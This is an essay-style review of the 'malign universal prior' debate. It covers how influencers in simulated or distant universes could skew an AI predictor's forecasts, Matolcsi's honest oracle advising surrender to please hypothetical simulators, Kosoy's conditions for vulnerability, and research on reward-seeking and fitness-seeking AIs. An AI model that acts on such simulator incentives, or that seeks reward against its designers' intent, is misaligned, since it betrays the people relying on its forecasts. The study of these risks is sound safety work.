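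Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether the civilisation can send a message without knowing the code. Cohen noted that swapping 0s and 1s in an output rule gives an equally likely rule, so nothing the inhabitants do can make a 1 more likely than a 0. Christiano answered that they send all the footage followed by a 1, rather than a single bit, perhaps using photons of two frequencies. A rule that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints the footage with its 0s and 1s swapped, so its output immediately fails to match the data. Any rule that prints the footage correctly must read the code as intended, so it also prints the final 1.

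Cohen conceded that the inhabitants are not totally ignorant, because writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world makes that string a little more likely to appear in its output. He still thought their control would be "extremely limited and imprecise". Christiano has the better argument on this point. The entropy bound limits guesses at a single rule, but Christiano's influencers need their message to appear in the output under only a small fraction of the rules, and the bound does not show that this fraction is too small. His defence of drawing lots is weaker, because it assumes the large lead that the argument is supposed to establish.

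Cohen's other challenge is harder to answer. If concentrating on data that matter to decision-makers is an advantage, a short program might do this directly, without a civilisation or an agenda, by searching possible worlds for such data and printing them in proportion to their weight in the universal prior. Cohen gave rough estimates for both programs, with 50 per cent intervals for where each estimate might end up after an hour's thought.

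| Component | Cohen's estimate, in bits | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before it is ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| It guesses a channel it can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| It chooses to send data that matter to decision-makers | 15 | 8–35 |
| It chooses to mislead | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the influencers | 96, later 81 | |
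| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures, the direct program has an advantage of at least 51 bits, a factor of about 2 × 10^15, so the forecast would not be misleading. The 5 bits for misleading reflect Cohen's guess that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control their output do so to survive, because they believe a wrong bit would end their simulation.

Christiano called the combined 20 bits for motivation, or one civilisation in a million, "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". He objected more strongly to the comparison. He argued that if a direct program may search through worlds for important data, another program may search for patterns that civilisations have built in order to be found, and he thought this second search was "extremely likely" to be simpler. Cohen's first impression was that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Nobody has written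 either program, so the exchange ended with the two sides relying on different intuitions about a fairly small number of bits.

### Steiner's estimate

Charlie Steiner set out in 2022 to show that the prior was not especially malign, but his own estimates changed his mind. He had expected the simple worlds where manipulators might live to be far outnumbered by the complicated worlds they would have to target. He estimated that the ordinary program needs perhaps a few hundred bits to describe our universe and under a few thousand to describe a simple computer within it. The program also needs a code that singles out this computer from all the others with the same design, across every branch of quantum history, and he thought this code would probably be much longer than the rest.

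The influencers also need a code, but theirs only has to single out one user of the prior from all the users in all universes. If somebody consults the prior only once in our entire universe, this code is barely longer than a description of the universe, and the influencers win easily. If every similar computer consults it, the two codes are about equally long, and the influencers lose because their full description must also specify their own world. A distinctive user, such as the first person to stake a crucial decision on the prior, is still vulnerable because they are easy to single out. In the inequality above, I is large when important uses of the prior are rare.

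Steiner was about 85 per cent confident in this analysis but considered the result mostly a curiosity. Nobody has a device that computes the universal prior, and the approximations people use are unaffected by programs they cannot run.

A commenter questioned whether a universe with so much usable computing power could have a short description. Steiner replied that a short program can run every Turing machine by advancing each of them a little at a time. The commenter pointed out that this is extremely slow, and that the necessary work has to finish before anything reads the influencers' message. Simple laws might therefore require a very late reading time, which would add to C unless the time were easy to describe.

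### Whether the influencers can model their audience

The argument so far has assumed that the influencers can search other universes for people who use the prior. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist objects that no computable universe can contain such people, then raises two objections to the idea of influencing people who use an approximation of the prior.

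The first difficulty is that the influencers would have to simulate themselves. The approximation they study runs many programs, including the one that computes the influencers' universe, so their simulation of its user contains a copy of their own world. That copy runs far more slowly than the original, because the simulation also has to compute galaxies and other programs that have nothing to do with them. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the user reads their output, that moment is already in the influencers' past.

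People who need answers in practice will choose a method that favours fast programs. A program that evolves life and then simulates other universes is very slow, so such a method gives it almost no weight, even though the influencers can model the people using the method. The influencers can affect the universal prior, but they cannot model anyone using it.

Steiner partly answered the problem of uncomputability. If a world contains a device that computes the prior, the influencers can simulate that world until someone is about to consult the device for the first time, then write down the data and the continuation they want. After that, they can follow every possible answer, which takes one extra bit for each bit of the answer. The ordinary program needs the same extra bits, because the device's answers look like noise to any Turing machine. This works for a world with such a device, or one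 whose inhabitants are patient enough to run an enormous approximation, but it doesn't let the influencers affect people who use fast methods.

One commenter compared the influencers to an expert, one of ten advising a government, who can work out what the government will trust without building a second one. Nostalgebraist replied that small errors can have large effects. For example, a thin layer of air next to an aircraft wing determines much of how the wing behaves, so a model that leaves it out predicts the flight incorrectly. An approximation to the universal prior contains civilisations using a coarser approximation, which may contain others using a still coarser one, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small at every level.

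The discussion then turned to reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device, giving random answers where necessary to avoid paradox. A commenter thought this randomness might reduce the influencers' message to noise, since a civilisation determined to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts can only receive something like a coin toss. Another replied that if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with the oracle's answers, those answers still convey 99 bits. Neither offered a model of the full situation. Nostalgebraist accepted that the influencers might reason about their audience without simulating it, and that understanding a prior well enough to steer it might take less computing power than using it, but objected that nobody had shown this, although the argument depends on it.

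### A prior that does not know it runs on a computer

Wyeth used to reject the argument on different grounds. He argued that if a predictor using the universal prior reasons correctly and concludes that someone may be simulating it, then we should take that possibility seriously too, and there is no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains what he had missed. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is a physical object inside it. The universal prior doesn't include that assumption, so under it the fact that the data come from a robot's sensor is a surprising coincidence. A civilisation that transmits only to decision-makers would account for the coincidence, so its program gains weight, even though the coincidence needed no explanation.

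Wyeth compares this to a person who finds it so unlikely that they would be a thinking being rather than a rock that they infer a creator who wanted thinking beings. The comparison helps explain why I matters so much in the calculations, since I measures, in bits, how improbable it is under the prior that the prior would be in use.

One could try to repair the prior by building in the missing knowledge. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests a version that updates on the fact that it is being used, but warns that a civilisation could still build many predictors and feed them the same data as ours. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, favours hypotheses that describe the physical world directly, with no separate rule connecting it to a sensor. Kosoy expects that the influencers would remain but lose their enormous advantage, and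 that a predictor could then protect itself by acting only when it is confident enough. Christiano doubts that this repair goes far enough, because the safeguard needs an honest hypothesis within about 30 bits of the leading one, and the influencers would still gain from concentrating on decisions that matter.

Wyeth now thinks the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", but still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The influencers need a simple universe with a lot of usable computing power, and they have to care about places they can never affect causally, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other influencers they cannot easily model. The user of the prior has to work out what the influencers want, and can probably do so only roughly.

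Wei Dai offered Wyeth a version in which the influencers' universe has the same laws as ours, so only the starting conditions and pointers differ in length. If each simulation of our world weighs about as much as the original, a trillion of them would together outweigh it by about 40 bits. Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion. Pointing to one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits more than pointing to a lone simulation, which supports his view.

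Wyeth also expects the prior to assign less probability to interference as more moments that are easy to single out pass without it. Fewer than 2^k moments have a description shorter than k bits, so such moments become rarer over time. Wei Dai replies that simulators can restart from the latest point in our untouched history, so their weight need not fall. Wyeth accepts that the worry could persist for many years in any case, especially around important decisions.

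### What the accuracy guarantees allow

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the usual proven result that the universal prior predicts accurately once it has enough observations from a computable source. John Wentworth, in another review of Xu's post, argued that influencers therefore can't manipulate the prior indefinitely. In the long run, he reasoned, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world, so anyone who keeps misleading it must eventually lose all their weight in the prior.

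The guarantee leaves room for deception. The prior gives the true continuation at least as much weight as the ordinary program contributes, so its total excess error over the whole sequence is at most the length of that program, L + S bits. Suppose that length is 1,000 bits. A forecast that gives the truth one chance in 1,024 when the ordinary program is certain of it adds 10 bits of excess error. The guarantee therefore allows 100 such forecasts, and a single one is enough to cause a lasting mistake if the decision based on it is irreversible.

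Wentworth identified another gap in the proof. It assumes a computable world, but a world whose events depend on the prior's predictions is not computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a related failure in an idealised agent that uses the universal prior to predict its own actions as well as its observations. The paper uses an earlier theorem about a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. The repeats are easy to predict, but if an adversary chooses the other bits in a way no program could, the prior may never become reliably confident of the repeats.

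Rescaling the prior so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1 solves this problem when the environment is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it also does so when the environment involves chance, or whether an agent choosing its own actions would ever produce such an adversarial sequence. Their theorems confirm that the usual guarantee can fail when an agent is part of what it predicts, but their model has no influencers, so the theorems neither prove nor refute Christiano's claim. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles resolve these particular failures neatly. In his reply to Wentworth, Christiano expected influencers to be just as much of a problem for a predictor that used a reflective oracle.

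Christiano also agreed with Wentworth that the malignity of the universal prior is "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". A predictor would be at risk only if it were much weaker than the agents it was reasoning about, and he thought there were other good reasons to avoid that position.

### Choosing the reference machine at random

Xu suggests using detailed historical data to choose the reference machine. This would take away the 20 to 30 bits the influencers gain by knowing which machine to target, but leave the rest of the comparison with ordinary physics largely unchanged. Because of the constant-factor bound between machines, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) calls surprisingly strong, a random choice can reduce the influencers' weight but cannot remove it. If both programs reach the new machine through the same translator, both lengthen by the same amount,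 so the shorter one stays shorter.

The defence therefore works only if the influencers' lead is smaller than the number of bits they lose. On Xu's figures, it would defeat a lead of 15 bits but not one of 100. It may also leave the user with a strange machine that needs a great deal of data before it predicts well. Predictions made with different machines eventually converge, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that relying on this convergence is in tension with relying on computable approximations. Someone who picks a machine at random and then approximates therefore cannot assume that the choice of machine will stop mattering.

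### Penalising running time

A speed prior penalises each program for its running time as well as its length. In the version Xu describes, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so each doubling adds one bit. Influencers have to evolve, master their physics and study other worlds before they can transmit anything useful, so Xu thinks faster programs might outweigh them.

A logarithmic penalty grows slowly with running time, though. A commenter on Steiner's post estimated that the observable universe contains about 10^185 of the smallest physically meaningful volumes and has lasted about 10^62 of the corresponding units of time. A program that computed each volume at each moment would take at least 10^247 steps, for a penalty of about 820 bits. An influencers' program that took a billion times longer would add only 30 bits. A strict time limit would exclude both programs and favour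 some efficient shortcut, but a commenter on Wyeth's post warned that this shortcut could be a predictor with its own goals.

Xu reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs can be malign too. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network that solves it, and a fast search may settle for a network that runs longer than necessary. The network could use the extra time to exert influence. *Some problems with making induction benign* adds that a hypothesis can reason about aliens in general terms without simulating them, and that this takes little code and little time. A commenter asked how such reasoning could predict what the aliens would transmit, and Steiner had the same doubt. Kosoy thinks the problem is not specific to Solomonoff induction, and so expects influencers to threaten speed priors too.

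A speed penalty would therefore probably stop the slow civilisations in Christiano's story, but a fast program might still reach the same result by reasoning. Whether it could depends on how much anyone can learn about distant civilisations without simulating them.

### Refusing to rely on the prior

Xu's remaining defence uses the kind of reasoning behind acausal trade. Our decision is some evidence about how others in our position will decide. If we refuse to use the universal prior because influencers may have corrupted it, civilisations elsewhere may refuse for the same reason. If they did, the influencers would have no decisions to affect through the prior, and so no reason to corrupt it.

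Nostalgebraist reached a different version in discussion with a commenter. If every civilisation lives in some program and uses the prior to work out which one, the potential influencers are also potential victims. By spending resources on deception, each would help make deception common among beings like itself, so they would all do better to abstain. Everyone could then go on using the prior safely. The commenter agreed that the influencers might well give up, but expected them to do so because sensible civilisations would check the prior's suggestions before acting on them. There might also be worlds of naive users who never learn to check.

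Almost every civilisation has to abstain for this to work. If one in a million still makes the attempt, W rises by only 20 bits. For W to rise by 100 bits, no more than one in 10^30 can make the attempt. The argument would not persuade causal decision theorists, since their restraint does not cause anyone else to abstain. Xu's version can also fail among the prior's users, because a civilisation with vast computing power might start using a close approximation as soon as it discovered the prior, before anyone had thought of the danger.

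In Steiner's estimate, as more civilisations stop using the prior, influencers need fewer bits to single out the few that continue, so they can concentrate on them. Each civilisation that stops reduces the total reward for influence but leaves the remaining users more exposed.

Refusing is also difficult for an agent whose beliefs all come from the prior. A commenter on Wyeth's post observed that the influencers' hypotheses would seem to such an agent like ordinary beliefs about the world rather than an attack. It would need other beliefs to justify rejecting them.

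## How simulated copies create influence without the universal prior

A civilisation that gave up the universal prior would still need a way to make predictions, and its new method might be open to the same influence. Matolcsi thinks Christiano's argument hardly depends on the prior, and supports this with a story about a machine that considers whether it is a copy.

### An oracle asked about a war

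Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle, a machine that always tries to predict the observable results of decisions honestly. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The humans ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve, in ten years, of how they handled the crisis. They want one probability for going to war and another for giving in.

The answer is easy on the ordinary evidence, because the humans would almost certainly win and the demands are burdensome and unjust. But the oracle's information also includes the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. If a fraction f of civilisations simulate minds in a given position, and each of them runs N copies for every original, then the simulated share of minds in that position is fN/(fN + 1). If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million copies, fN is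 1,000 and the share is 99.9 per cent.

The oracle concludes that it is probably in a "solipsist" simulation, which contains only itself and its observations. Nobody has interfered with its observations so far, but the simulators would have no need to until it had given its answer. It then considers why anyone would run such a copy. One natural motive is to influence oracles in base reality, which will reason the same way and conclude that they are probably copies.

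The oracle next estimates what the simulators want. Human values seem unusual to it and the aliens' values more typical of civilisations in general, so it concludes that the simulators probably favour the aliens. (Matolcsi remarks that it could have been the other way round.) In their simulations, the oracle will later see the president disapprove if it recommended war and approve if it recommended surrender. It therefore forecasts approval for surrender, and the humans give up the territory.

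Some invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that, on the ordinary evidence, approval has a 95 per cent chance after war and 20 per cent after surrender. Suppose also that 999 of every 1,000 oracles in this position are in simulations rigged for surrender. The chance of observing approval after war is then 0.001 × 0.95, or about 0.1 per cent. After surrender it is 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.20, or about 99.9 per cent.

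The oracle is giving its true forecast, not trying to earn a reward. When a commenter accused it of an elementary mistake, Matolcsi replied that it is honestly reporting what it expects to observe, and that most beings in its position really are in simulations. Another commenter called the oracle defective because it predicts well in simulated worlds and terribly in the worlds where its users are real. Matolcsi and the second commenter are both right, because the users wanted to know about their own world but asked the oracle to forecast its own observations.

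Matolcsi does not claim the idea is new. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested using it to deter a rogue AI. Humans would resolve that if they ever had a safe AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead, and treat each one according to how it had treated humans. A rogue AI that could not rule out being one of these copies would have a reason to spare its makers. Bostrom named the general effect "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that a young AI takes far less computing power to simulate than a mature one spread across galaxies, so a young AI should take the possibility seriously, and might try to please simulators who do not exist. Nelson and Bostrom both thought this might restrain a dangerous AI, whereas in Matolcsi's story the AI is honest from the start and the people who rely on it lose.

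### Four premises

The story needs four things to be true:

1. Copies are cheap to run.
2. Pivotal moments are worth copying, and the simulators copy them in order to influence decisions.
3. A copy cannot tell that it is a copy.
4. A copy can guess what the simulators want.

The claim that copies take few resources to make is the easiest of these to defend. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) considers the millennium in which a species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Biological minds living through that period use an extremely small fraction of the energy available in the universe. Matolcsi concludes that simulations of such minds would vastly outweigh the originals even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that a civilisation spanning a galaxy used a billionth of its resources to run them.

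A rough calculation supports his claim. Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each use about 4 × 10^−16 of the Sun's output, and a thousand years is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars with one such species, the originals therefore use about 4 × 10^−34 of the energy the stars produce over their lifetimes. A billionth of a billionth of that energy, or 10^−18, is more than 10^15 times as much. Even if each simulated mind used a million times the energy of a brain, the simulations would outnumber the originals by more than a billion to one.

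But this treats a chance as if it were a known proportion. If one in a billion of a vast number of civilisations runs such simulations, the average holds. If the uncertainty is instead about a single fact that applies to all of them, such as whether anyone can simulate a mind at all, then there are almost certainly no copies anywhere. You would then need the self-indication assumption to conclude that you are probably a copy. This rule gives a possible world more weight the more observers like you it contains. Matolcsi thinks it is generally closer to the truth than its main rival, but philosophers disagree about it.

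One commenter doubted that solipsist simulations would take few resources if they had to be detailed and consistent. Matolcsi's argument doesn't need them, because simulating all of humanity on Earth would still take few resources compared with those of an entire universe, whose future some early decisions may determine.

The argument is weaker on the simulators' motive. They might copy important moments out of curiosity or for entertainment, which would give them no reason to falsify the president's verdict. Suppose a share s of all oracles in this position are in simulations rigged for surrender, and the rest observe what they would in reality. Surrender gets the better forecast if s + 0.20(1 − s) is greater than 0.95(1 − s), which requires s to be above 43 per cent. So even if most oracles are copies, the argument works only if a large share of all oracles are copies run for influence.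 Matolcsi calls this part of the oracle's reasoning "pretty speculative" and says he has low confidence in it.

Running the copies also has no causal effect on the oracle in base reality, which never observes them and can only predict how many there are. Simulators who follow causal decision theory therefore have no reason to take part, as is also the case when a predictor only reasons about the universal prior.

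A commenter suggested that a copy could find out what it is by basing decisions on chaotic events, such as whether a falling leaf hits the left or right side of someone's face. The weather depends on the state of the whole planet, so a simulation of one person could not reproduce it. Matolcsi replied that the simulators could use a random number generator to decide where the leaf lands. They would lose no useful information, because they could never trace how one leaf's fall was related to anything else. The suggestion makes it harder to reproduce one particular history exactly, but the simulators in the story need only a believable oracle facing the same choice.

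Several commenters thought the simulators' wishes impossible to guess. Computing power is useful for almost any goal, so you can infer very little about the simulators' values from their having enough of it to simulate you. Matolcsi answered that a superintelligent AI should be able to learn something about the distribution of values, and that any information at all would be enough. On the figures above, he is right about which option is more likely to be approved. If 500 of every 1,000 oracles are in simulations rigged for surrender, 499 are in simulations rigged for war and one is in base reality, the chance of approval is 50.02 per cent after surrender and 49.995 per cent after war. But users who saw two figures that close would not risk a planet on the difference. To produce a forecast that people would act on, the oracle needs a fairly confident guess about what the simulators want.

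Matolcsi suggests that every possible simulator might want us to hand power to an AI that works out the distribution of simulators' values and serves it. Each simulator would get something from this, and a predictor could expect them to want it without knowing what any particular simulator is like.

None of the premises involves short programs. Earlier writers asked, for example, whether civilisations arise in very simple universes and can reach an easily described place in them. Matolcsi regards these questions as "basically irrelevant", because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more copies. (If there are infinitely many copies, counting them requires some measure, and the universal prior could supply one.) Wyeth, who then still rejected the whole line of argument, agreed that this was the correct generalisation. He added that it showed how little the original argument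 had rested on reliable calculation.

### Kosoy's three conditions

In the review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy names three conditions that make a predictor vulnerable, whether or not it uses the universal prior:

- It prefers simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions. Kosoy calls such an agent "cartesian".
- It can reason well enough to work out metacosmology, which is Kosoy's name for the study of which universes, civilisations and values are likely across all simple laws of physics.

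Kosoy illustrates them with a fable. A being of godlike intelligence wakes without memories inside a chalk circle. Seven wizards have spent thirty years on a spell to summon it, because creatures from an abyss are about to break into their world. The being wants to help whoever summoned it and soon understands this world well enough to see that the repair is easy. But it is still puzzled about why it is the Holy One, as the wizards call it, and not a milkmaid or a clump of sea water.

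The simulation hypothesis does not explain the simple laws of the wizards' world particularly well. But it explains very well why the Holy One has the point of view it does, because simulators would have reason to concentrate on that point of view. The Holy One decides that the simulators are the ones who really summoned it, estimates what they want, and starts doing it.

Kosoy does not think the danger can be avoided through the first or third condition. Any powerful agent must prefer simple explanations, so the danger could extend even to neural networks. Relying on a machine to be too weak for metacosmology is dangerous because that protection fails as the machine improves. Kosoy's proposed repair therefore targets the remaining condition, replacing cartesian hypotheses with descriptions of the physical world.

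The second condition also explains why a machine and its users could disagree about whether they are in a simulation. Kosoy points out that a milkmaid would find the idea less convincing than the Holy One does, because few simulators would target a milkmaid. In a similar scene by Matolcsi, a farmer handed over to the aliens asks the oracle why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The oracle replies that this would be a good point if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence the oracle has just heard.

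A commenter on Kosoy's review found the fable unlike human reasoning. The commenter argued that people grow attached to the particular person in front of them, and said no argument about distant simulators would persuade them to stab a family member. An AI could perhaps work similarly, stopping to ask for guidance whenever a plan seemed good in one respect and terrible in another. Kosoy answered that people do accept harm for a greater good, as when surgeons cut patients open, and that some have done strange things because they believed in heaven and hell. Kosoy also argued that a machine that stopped at every small conflict would never act, while one that tolerated small conflicts would end up acting on the simulation hypothesis, because to a cartesian agent that hypothesis is astronomically more likely than the truth.

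The commenter then asked whether Kosoy, after enough study, would also side with the simulators, and if not, why a clever machine would. Kosoy replied that we find metacosmology unpersuasive because nobody knows it yet, and that we might take it much more seriously if it explained the precise value of a physical constant that no other theory could account for. This is a fair reply about what a superintelligence might believe, but no such explanation exists, which shows how demanding the third condition is.

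Christiano proposed a different solution in the same discussion. He thought an agent that judges policies by their consequences should be safe, because hostile hypotheses might dominate its predictions of its own experiences but would not dominate the things it considers morally valuable.

### Weighing stakes instead of probabilities

Matolcsi's main remedy follows the same idea. He thinks the humans' biggest mistake was to ask for a probability when they cared about something else. If they are in base reality, large parts of a universe depend on their decision. If they are in a simulation run with little computing power, they control only what the simulators have allotted them. People who care about the total good they do should therefore multiply each probability by how much depends on their decision in that case.

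This example again has 1,000 oracles, with 999 in simulations and one in base reality. The users in base reality control a million units of resources, and the users in each simulation control one unit. Users get the full benefit of the resources they control if a decision turns out well, and nothing if it turns out badly. The chances of success are the same as before.

| | One oracle in base reality | 999 oracles in simulations | Total |
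|---|---|---|---|
| Units at stake for each oracle's users | 1,000,000 | 1 | |
| Expected value of war | 950,000 | 0 | 950,000 |
| Expected value of surrender | 200,000 | 999 | 200,999 |

Counted by probability, surrender wins by about 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Counted by stakes, war wins by nearly five to one.

To reverse this, the simulators would have to make up the gap of 750,000 units. They could run more than 750,000 copies that control one unit each, or let each of the 999 copies control about 751 units. Both options take the same total resources. Splitting fixed resources among more copies no longer helps, because each copy has proportionately less at stake. A civilisation therefore can no longer gain a great deal of influence with a few short simulations, which was what made the scheme attractive.

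Matolcsi applies the rule to himself. While writing about simulations, he thought he was probably in one, since simulators might be especially curious about how young civilisations regard the idea. If he were on a beach instead, he would put the chance that he was in a solipsist simulation below 50 per cent. He thought there was a decent chance that when he finished writing, he would see a message of thanks in the sky just before the simulators ended that branch. He would still have refused a 100-dollar bet on the message appearing, because the money would be worthless if he won.

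The protection depends on what the decision-maker values. Someone who cares only about their own next experience, and counts every copy's experience equally, will still surrender, because 999 of every 1,000 such experiences are in simulations. Matolcsi admits he has no really good answer for selfish people and suggests that the ordinary idea of selfishness may not be coherent when there are copies.

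His 2026 post uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show how values affect even a simple probability. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. If she bets money on heads every time she wakes, she breaks even at odds that imply a probability of one in three, because she places the bet twice after tails.

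Now suppose the prize is a piece of chocolate, and Beauty thinks that eating it twice and forgetting both times is no better than eating it once. Each time she wakes, she can choose a bet that wins the chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a gamble that wins it with probability p. Betting on heads gets her chocolate half the time. The gamble gets her chocolate at least once with probability p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² after tails. The two choices are equally good when p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p is about 0.382. Changing only the prize and how she values a repeated experience has raised her probability of heads from 0.333 to 0.382.

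A commenter objected that expected values still require probabilities for different worlds, which brings back the original difficulty. Matolcsi replied that others can change your probability of being somewhere by creating more copies of you there, but that a tiny simulation adds almost nothing to an expected value. His reply addresses the threat from copies that take few resources to make, but leaves open which probabilities to give the worlds themselves. A decision-maker who gets the million-to-one ratio badly wrong may still choose badly.

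Another commenter wanted to design the oracle to optimise only for the accuracy of its answers to its makers in base reality, not in simulations. In the example, this restores the ordinary forecasts of 95 and 20 per cent without the need to compare resources. Matolcsi similarly assumes he is not in a simulation when he answers everyday questions such as the chance of rain. However, an oracle built this way would also ignore simulators who had something real to offer.

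### Simulators who pay

Matolcsi makes an exception for cases where a simulation is very large or where simulators reward people inside it with resources outside it. He does not count this as manipulation. If the reward is real, he calls it "a fair deal" and thinks it should influence the decision.

Suppose the simulators will give the users of each copy 1,000 units in the outer universe in return for surrender. The 999 copies' users would then get 999,999 units in all, including what they control inside the simulations. Surrender is worth about 1.2 million units in total and war is still worth 950,000, so surrender is better even when the users take the stakes into account. The humans in base reality would lose territory and never receive the payment, so they would accept only if they valued what their counterparts receive elsewhere. This would be acausal trade. Humans could make such offers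 too, for example by promising planets to simulated AIs that spare their makers.

As a first approximation, Matolcsi still advises treating decisions in base reality as much more important, because he expects base realities to be far larger in total than the simulations inside them. A commenter expected the simulators to lose more from manipulation than they gained, and advised them to trade instead. The calculation above supports this view as long as the decision-maker weighs stakes, because the simulators then have to give the territory's owners as much as it is worth to them. The deal makes sense only if the territory is worth more than that to the simulators.

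If an agent takes stakes into account, a swindler could exploit it by promising an enormous reward outside the simulation. One commenter imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and offers infinite resources in return, and argued that an agent open to such offers would not survive for long. In the example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion units is worth as much as everything the humans control. The humans would need some reason to think that the simulators could deliver what they offered and would keep their word, though no one in base reality can check either.

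### Would AI systems respond to distant incentives?

Weighing stakes protects an agent only if it cares about something beyond its own observations, and an AI trained by reward might not. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and then acting on it. Reward-hacking is getting high reward through actions the model's designers did not intend. A model would be seeking reward without hacking if it noticed that it could cheat on a programming test, reasoned that a grader would probably catch it, and solved the problem properly.

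A model that wanted reward for its own sake would be in much the same position as Matolcsi's oracle. High reward in a simulation would be worth as much to it as high reward in base reality, so the number of copies would matter again and the resources at stake would not. Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the general question in the title of a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

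*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, Redwood Research, May 2026) treats this kind of influence as a possibility. Fitness-seekers are AIs that pursue reward, continued deployment or something similar. Many of them would be so easy to satisfy that other misaligned AIs, or humans trying to take power, could readily win them over. They "might even be susceptible to remote incentives", which an outsider could provide without infiltrating the AI project. A simulator in another universe would be an extreme example of such an outsider.

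Experiments have so far addressed the more basic question of whether training makes models seek reward at all. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, describes a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which it earned reward for answers that a program could verify. They trained each version on synthetic documents about what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, such as users or the law, then compared the versions to see whether further reinforcement learning changed whom the model tried to please. vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect.

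It also matters why a model seeks reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by researchers who worked on the original test, singles out models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later. Such a model has a goal beyond the reward, so it might weigh the stakes as Matolcsi recommends and ignore simulations that take few resources to run. It could still make a deal with simulators who offered to advance its goal.

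A commenter thought that training would not produce anything like Matolcsi's oracle, because devotion to a hypothetical god is a poor way to earn reward from an actual grader. Matolcsi agreed that training won't produce such oracles and called his argument mostly a thought experiment, with little relevance in the near term. Researchers could check part of this by adapting the method of the Apollo Research and OpenAI test. They could train a model on documents saying that distant simulators will reward one kind of answer and its actual grader will reward another, then see which kind it gives.

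## Why measure rather than computing power may be the currency

In the argument from simulated copies, a civilisation's influence depends on how many copies it runs. Suppose two civilisations simulate Matolcsi's oracle, one running a million copies and the other a billion. An oracle that counts copies will think itself 1,000 times as likely to be in one of the second civilisation's simulations as in one of the first's, so the second civilisation will have about 99.9 per cent of the simulators' influence on the oracle's forecast. A civilisation that wanted more influence would need more computers, and the most influential simulators would probably live in the largest universes.

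This works only if the number of copies is finite. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* uses black holes to illustrate the problem. Each black hole has a tiny chance of emitting any given arrangement of matter, including a brain that makes exactly your observations. In a cosmos with infinitely many black holes, the probability that someone makes any given observation is one.

Counting can't settle the ratio of simulated oracles to originals in an infinite universe. Suppose there are infinitely many inhabited planets, each with one original oracle and a million simulated ones. Matching them planet by planet gives a million simulations per original. But both groups are infinite, so you could also pair every original with exactly one simulation and have none left over, and neither matching is more correct than the other. You could count inside a limited region and let the region grow, but the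 answer may depend on how it grows, and this method can't compare universes that share no space.

Matolcsi concedes that this affects his own argument. In an infinite universe, it is undefined whether simulated centuries outnumber real ones, or whether base realities control more resources than simulations do. His advice to weigh stakes instead of probabilities therefore needs a measure as much as the oracle's reasoning does. The measure has to give some copies more weight than others, because infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity.

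### Weighting observers by their descriptions

Wei Dai proposed a measure of this kind, called UDASSA, on a mailing list devoted to the idea that everything possible exists. The name stands for the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) plus the absolute self-selection assumption. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Christiano seems to have reinvented the measure in 2011, after Dai had given it up in favour of updateless decision theory.

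Finney (2005) described the theory as his current view in *UD + ASSA*, a post to the same mailing list. A fuller version, *Summary of UDASSA*, divides conscious life into observer-moments, each too short to contain any perceptible change. Under the theory, an observer should reason as if their present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with the chance of each depending on its measure. The measure is roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest program that outputs the observer-moment.

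Finney strongly suspected that most of an observer's measure comes from programs with two parts. One part computes a universe, and the other finds the observer inside it. If these take u bits and a bits, the observer's weight is

2^(−(u + a)).

The second part works as an address. Nobody has proved that two-part programs dominate, and what follows depends on it.

This rule can give infinitely many copies a finite total weight. Suppose an identical observer lives on each of infinitely many numbered planets, and each observer's address is the planet's number. One standard way of encoding whole numbers uses 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits each for 2 and 3, 5 bits each for 4 to 7, and so on. Relative to the weight of their universe, the observer on planet 1 has a weight of 1/2, the next two have 1/8 each, and the next four have 1/32 each. The groups have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which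 add up to 1. The observers on the first 1,023 planets have 99.9 per cent of the total.

### The ceiling on a universe's weight

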